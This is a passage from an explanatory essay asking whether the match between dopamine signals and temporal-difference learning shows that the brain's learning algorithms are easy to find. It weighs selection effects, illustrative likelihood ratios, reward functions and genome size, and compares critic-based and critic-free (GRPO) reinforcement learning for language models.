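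Animals face some of the same restrictions. An animal cannot keep a perfect record of everything that happened before a reward, so it also has reason to learn from shorter stretches of experience. But it has to work out for itself what counts as a situation, when one situation ends and the next begins, and which situations to compare. The designers answered most of these questions before the searches began. Their results are therefore good evidence that TD learning is easy to assemble from suitable parts, but much weaker evidence that those parts are easy to find.

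A harder test would give the search simpler parts. Co-Reyes and colleagues cite AutoML-Zero, a 2020 project that built supervised learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. A similar search could look for rules that handle delayed reward, starting with some memory but no stored values and no marked "next situation". This would show whether evolution by trial and error can produce the components of TD learning as well as combine them.

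## Does the match show that the brain's algorithms are easy to find?

A rule that both evolution and engineers found may be easy to find, or it may be one of the few rules that work. Premise 3 depends on the rule being easy to find, and premise 4 is that the brain's other learning algorithms are like it. Many people who write about dopamine and TD learning instead claim that the match shows the rule is good.

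### A good rule can be hard to find

Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that finding a known algorithm in the brain is "strong support" for including it in a general intelligence system. They concluded that if an algorithm performs worse than engineers hoped but turns out to be central to the brain, more work on it will probably be worthwhile. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) applies the same reasoning to distributional reinforcement learning. It says the evidence from mice "validates" the method, since the brain is the most intelligent thing we know of and already uses it.

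Neither article says that such algorithms are easy to find. Hassabis and colleagues assume that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine work, so they want engineers to look to the brain for guidance.

The match does not show that TD learning was easy to find. Two searches can both end at TD learning, however long each takes, because little else solves the problem of delayed reward. To judge how easy it was to find, we would need to know how long the searches took and how many others failed. At least twenty years passed between the publication of Bellman's equation and Witten's 1977 paper, and nobody knows how long evolution took.

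The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman, who helped extend the dopamine theory to predictions about things other than reward, was more cautious than the DeepMind researchers in a 2024 essay in *Biological Cybernetics*. He argued that many of the most useful ideas in neurobiology came from other fields, such as information theory and statistical mechanics. In his view, scientists need some idea of what to look for before they can find an algorithm in their recordings. One of his examples is Sutton and Barto's work on conditioning. Their 1981 and 1990 papers drew on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used the full TD algorithm. By then, their understanding of the problem that a learner has to solve had changed.

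Gershman still thinks a match is a fairly good sign that an algorithm is on the right track. But if the theory has to come first, neuroscientists will mostly recognize algorithms that someone has already invented. The variety among dopamine neurons looked like measurement error until engineers had developed distributional learning. Existing recordings may also contain activity that nobody can explain because it comes from other algorithms. The known matches would then mostly involve algorithms that people found easy to invent, and we could learn little from them about the rest.

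### What evolution's success can show

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined a broader version of the argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so perhaps engineers will manage it too. But we would find that intelligence had evolved here however unlikely that was. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on one of those planets.

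The same selection effect applies to learning rules. If human intelligence depends on TD learning, people will find TD learning in their own brains even if it was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

Species outside the human line of descent provide better evidence, because our existence did not require them to evolve anything in particular. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use, and Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as evidence that these abilities were not extremely hard to evolve from that starting point. By this reasoning, a TD error in an insect would be stronger evidence that TD learning is easy to evolve than one in a monkey.

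They caution that a common ancestor may already have had the part that was hard to evolve. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of those lineages already had. Dopamine and its receptors could have played a similar role in learning. They also caution that two animals can behave alike while using different algorithms, and that evolution or engineers may be able to build on only one of them. A chess program beats people at chess, but its methods do not easily transfer to other tasks. A fly that learns from prediction errors without bootstrapping might have a similarly limited rule.

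Engineers' discovery of TD learning largely avoids this selection effect, because our existence does not guarantee that anyone would write the rule down in the 1970s, even if it guarantees that evolution found it. The history of engineering is therefore better evidence than the recordings from monkeys about how easy the brain's algorithms are to find.

A rule that was easy for evolution to find may still be hard for people, because evolution could try so many variations. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. They also estimated that simulating all the nervous systems of the past billion years in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Finding a single learning rule would take only a small fraction of that effort, but evolution also had to produce the components that designers supplied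 in the computer searches.

### How much one match is worth

Some invented numbers show how quickly the evidence can weaken. Suppose a particular engineering rule has a 0.6 chance of matching the brain's if such rules are easy for engineers to find, and a 0.1 chance if they are hard to find. A match is then six times as likely if the rules are easy to find. This factor of six is the likelihood ratio. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be 86% confident, after seeing a match, that the rules are easy to find.

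Now suppose the engineers borrowed ideas from psychology. Their rule could then resemble the brain's even if such rules are hard to find, because they already had part of the answer from studies of animal behaviour. If borrowing raises the chance of a match in the hard case from 0.1 to 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.5.

Choosing the best match from several candidates has a similar effect. Suppose scientists compare ten engineering rules with the brain and report only that one of them matched. If such rules are easy to find, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, which is almost 1. If they are hard to find, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The ratio of the two chances is again about 1.5.

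| Invented case | Chance of the evidence if rules are easy to find | Chance if they are hard to find | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that they are easy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, chosen in advance, with no borrowing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| One rule, with borrowing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| At least one match among ten rules, with no borrowing | 0.9999 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 61% |
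| At least one match among ten rules, with borrowing | 0.9999 | 0.994 | 1.01 | 50% |

With both problems at once, the match is almost no evidence that the brain's algorithms are easy to find. The numbers are only illustrative, and others would make the argument stronger. For example, borrowing might also help engineers in the easy case. If it raised their chance of success there from 0.6 to 0.8, the ratio for a single rule would be 2 instead of 1.5.

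TD learning probably falls between the best and worst cases in the table. Sutton and Barto borrowed from psychology, but animal experiments did not give them the formula, and Witten reached it with less help.

The number of candidate rules is harder to determine. A defender of the argument could reply that nobody tried ten rules on the monkey recordings and kept the best. Dayan and Montague already knew TD learning when they saw Schultz's results, and it was a leading method for the kind of problem the monkeys faced. If there were only three serious candidates, the ratio without borrowing would be about 3.5. The objection is stronger against later claims about dopamine, because by then researchers had many versions of TD learning to choose from.

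Counting the failures would help a great deal. In the invented example, suppose scientists reported the results for all ten rules and exactly one matched. That result would be about 250 times as likely if rules were hard to find as if they were easy, when six matches would be typical. The evidence would favour the easy case only if at least four of the ten matched.

Nobody has such a count for real algorithms. Distributional learning is a small change to TD learning, so the two are not separate successes. The transformer is a prominent candidate for a failure. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers are "almost a counter-example" to the idea that neuroscience drives progress in AI, because they look so unlike anything he expects to find in a brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* makes a similar point,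 noting that transformers have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. But scientists know too little about the brain to be sure that a method has no counterpart there, so failures are hard to count too.

### What the learning rule leaves out

An animal or a machine needs much more than a rule for correcting predictions. It also needs a reward function, which determines what counts as reward. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If someone swapped the two numbers, the same learning rule would make the program very good at losing.

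Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses this example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He says that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs about what the reward should be and spends the rest on how to maximize it. He says neuroscientists interested in AI have also neglected the subject. They study how dopamine changes connections in the cortex and striatum, but few study how the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what is rewarding.

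Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist, takes a similar view in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two. On this view, premise 4 could be roughly right about learning rules, but engineers would still lack much of what makes a brain work.

Songbirds show how much a reward function can involve. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, then practises its own version thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, so the bird performs without trying to correct its song. A prediction-error rule could help the bird improve, but it does not explain how the bird stores the model song, compares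 its own notes with that song, or knows when to stop practising.

The types of cell in the brain suggest that functions like these required a lot of evolution. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the mouse brain that classify neurons by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but relatively few types. The hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions have far more types, many of them found in only one small area. Chen and Macosko propose that evolution enlarges the brain's learning areas by copying the same units, as an engineer might add layers to a neural network, but extends the areas that control innate drives and reflexes by adding new types of cell.

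The number of cell types is only a rough guide to how complicated the brain's reward function is. Many of these cells control breathing, swallowing and other bodily functions that an AI system does not need. Engineers may also want rewards unlike an animal's, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly, which is much simpler than hunger or shame.

A learner also needs a state representation, which TD learning does not supply, and planning requires a model of how one situation leads to another. Marblestone told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that the cortex might learn by predicting any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model mainly predicts what comes next. He stressed that nobody knows which algorithm the cortex uses. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether engineers have already found that algorithm,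 which may be the most important one.

### The argument from a small genome

The best general reason to accept premise 4 comes from the size of the human genome and has little to do with dopamine. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome therefore cannot specify the strength of each connection, and must instead contain fairly short instructions for building a brain that learns them.

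Byrnes goes further in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, suggesting that as much as 96% of the human brain by volume starts out useless to the animal and has to learn everything it does. Byrnes later warned that the article contains important errors, mainly about anatomy, but still defends the idea that much of the brain learns from scratch.

The speed of human evolution supports the same conclusion. The cortex doubled in size in the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Chen and Macosko attribute this mostly to extra copies of existing units. Using a model based on the timing of major events in evolution, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that probably at most one extremely unlikely step has occurred since that separation. If so, human intelligence probably did not require a long series of new learning algorithms that were each very hard to find.

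But a short algorithm can still be hard to find. An eight-digit code is short, yet guessing it may take 100 million attempts. A search goes faster if partly correct answers work better than wrong ones, as they seem to have done when a computer search evolved Q-learning. Nobody knows whether the same is true of the cortex's learning algorithm. The genome is small, so the brain's learning rules are probably compact enough for people to understand, but we can't tell from the genome's size how long it will take to discover them.

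### Why do animals need fewer examples?

Machines tend to need more experience than animals do to learn, which may mean that engineers don't yet have the brain's learning rules. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Byrnes compares a person, who can learn to drive with a little instruction and about a week of practice, with a self-driving car, which took dozens of experts fifteen years and 5 billion dollars. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* lists efficient use of data among the lessons AI could take from neuroscience.

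Readers of Byrnes's article replied that the comparison is unfair to the machine. A new driver has already spent more than a dozen years seeing, moving and watching other people drive, and engineers have spent over a century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human drivers. One reader concluded that these advantages explain much of the difference, and that better reward functions do not seem to be the main cause.

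The reply is convincing about driving but doesn't cover every case. Burke's mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, which a TD learner with a fixed learning rate does not do. That difference seems to lie in the learning rule itself. To test the objection fairly, researchers would need to give an animal and a machine similar earlier experience and then compare how fast they learn something new.

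In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes also considers what would follow if the main learning algorithm behind human intelligence were still unknown and very different from today's neural networks. He assumes this without arguing for it. If it is true, the match with dopamine concerns a part of the brain's learning that engineers already understand, and it provides very little evidence about how hard the rest will be to find.

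### From backgammon to Go

Finding TD learning did not quickly lead to machines that could learn a wide range of tasks. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro at IBM had an early success with TD-Gammon, a program that used TD learning to learn backgammon by playing thousands of games against itself. It eventually played at the level of human experts. Balcombe writes that Sutton had discovered a trick that evolution worked out more than 500 million years ago, but the evidence from insects does not support so definite a date.

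Backgammon suited the method unusually well. The dice lead players into many different positions even if they always choose the same kind of move, so the program explored the game without being programmed to. Each position also contains everything a player needs to choose the next move, so Tesauro didn't have to decide what counted as a state.

In 2013, DeepMind introduced a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It used Watkins's Q-learning, then almost 25 years old, with a deep neural network to estimate the values. It also used experience replay, which stores past events so the program can learn from them again later. Successive moments in a game are very similar, and a network that learns from them in order can become unstable. Replay mixes them with older events. According to Hassabis and colleagues, this method was directly inspired by theories of how the hippocampus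 and cortex share the work of memory.

Marblestone told Patel that DeepMind worked on TD learning partly because of the dopamine findings. If so, TD learning's success in games is not entirely independent of the evidence from the dopamine recordings.

Hassabis and colleagues also name Go among the achievements of TD methods and related techniques. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo relied on a network that estimated the value of each position, but DeepMind trained that network on the final results of games, without bootstrapping.

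Engineers had the rule before they could build these programs, because they also needed much faster computers, ways to train deep networks and methods such as replay. Even if the brain's other rules were easy to find, finding them might not be enough, since each might need its own supporting technology.

The next delay could be shorter. Byrnes pointed out that only seven years separated AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012, from the language model GPT-2. Engineers could reuse much of the existing hardware, software and expertise for a new brain-like algorithm. Byrnes thought there was a more than 25% chance that they could go from understanding such an algorithm to using it on an industrial scale in less than ten years.

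### Language models that do without values

Language models offer a more recent test of whether AI needs the brain's rule. After a model learns to predict text, engineers usually train it further with rewards. The reward may come from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether a solution is correct. Methods like Q-learning play only a small part in this training. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a language model has far too many possible outputs for engineers to estimate a value for each one.

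For years, the standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the model's policy can change in one update. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as the principal algorithm for training models on human feedback. PPO normally has an actor and a critic, like the controller that Barto, Sutton and Anderson used to balance a pole. The actor is the language model, and the critic uses the part of the answer written so far to predict the reward.

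The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method without a critic, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's score depends on how its reward compares with the group's average:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. GRPO typically gives every token in an answer the same score (*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, 2026).

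The table uses an invented example to show what this leaves out. The model makes a mistake, later fixes it, and reaches the correct answer. A critic estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward for a correct answer is 1.

| Step in the answer | Critic's estimate before | Critic's estimate after | TD error | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful idea | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
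| A mistake | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| A correction | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| The right answer | 0.9 | 1 (reward) | +0.1 | +1.7 |

The TD errors show where the mistake is, but GRPO reinforces it along with everything else. PPO usually adds a shrinking share of the later TD errors to each one, much as Sutton's λ does, so its scores differ less sharply from step to step. *A Brief Overview* (2026) says that GRPO's uniform scores make it extremely difficult to tell which tokens deserve the credit.

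Engineers accepted this drawback because critics also cause problems. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a separate critic of the same size doubles that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The critic also has to predict from half an answer whether the whole will be right, which is very hard. Early in training it is often wrong, and its errors can push the model in the wrong direction. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GRPO became the most popular method for reasoning tasks after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

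GRPO still compares reward with an expectation, so it has a kind of prediction error. It resembles the policy-gradient methods of the early 1990s, except that it compares each reward with the group's average instead of the usual reward. However, it lacks bootstrapping, the part of TD learning that made the match with dopamine striking.

A language model can be trained without bootstrapping because a computer can return to the same question and try again. A rat that has taken a wrong turn cannot go back to the same moment in the same state and try other routes. A language model can also write a whole answer before it learns from the result, whereas an animal that waited for the final outcome might starve before it learned anything. Animals and language models face different versions of the credit assignment problem, so it is not surprising that different learning rules suit them.

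Marblestone was still surprised that the approach worked so well. At the end of 2025, he told Patel that it was conceptually a very crude form of reinforcement learning, even compared with the Atari program from a decade earlier.

Some researchers have since tried to bring learned values back. *TDRM* (2025) uses TD learning to train the network that scores each step of a model's reasoning, so that each step's score depends partly on the estimates for later steps. It reports that language models trained with these scores learned mathematics more efficiently than several alternatives. *TPPO* (2026) keeps the critic but changes how it represents value, so that the estimate builds up bit by bit as the answer grows. It also describes other recent attempts to improve critics, including one that trains them to choose among ranges of value, in a format similar to C51's. These methods all aim to give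 credit to the right parts of an answer. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that GRPO leaves this problem unsolved.

The success of GRPO shows that engineers can train strong reasoning models without the brain's rule. It is also evidence against using the match to predict which methods will work best. Hassabis and colleagues advised engineers to keep working on a disappointing algorithm if the brain uses it. But many engineers who train language models dropped learned values when critics caused problems, and their models still improved.

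That could change as models take on longer tasks. Repeating a short mathematics problem many times takes little time or compute, but repeating a week of work takes a lot, and a model that acts in the real world may be unable to return to its starting point. Like an animal, it would then have good reason to learn before the final outcome arrives. Engineers might return to bootstrapping under those conditions even if nobody had ever recorded a dopamine neuron.
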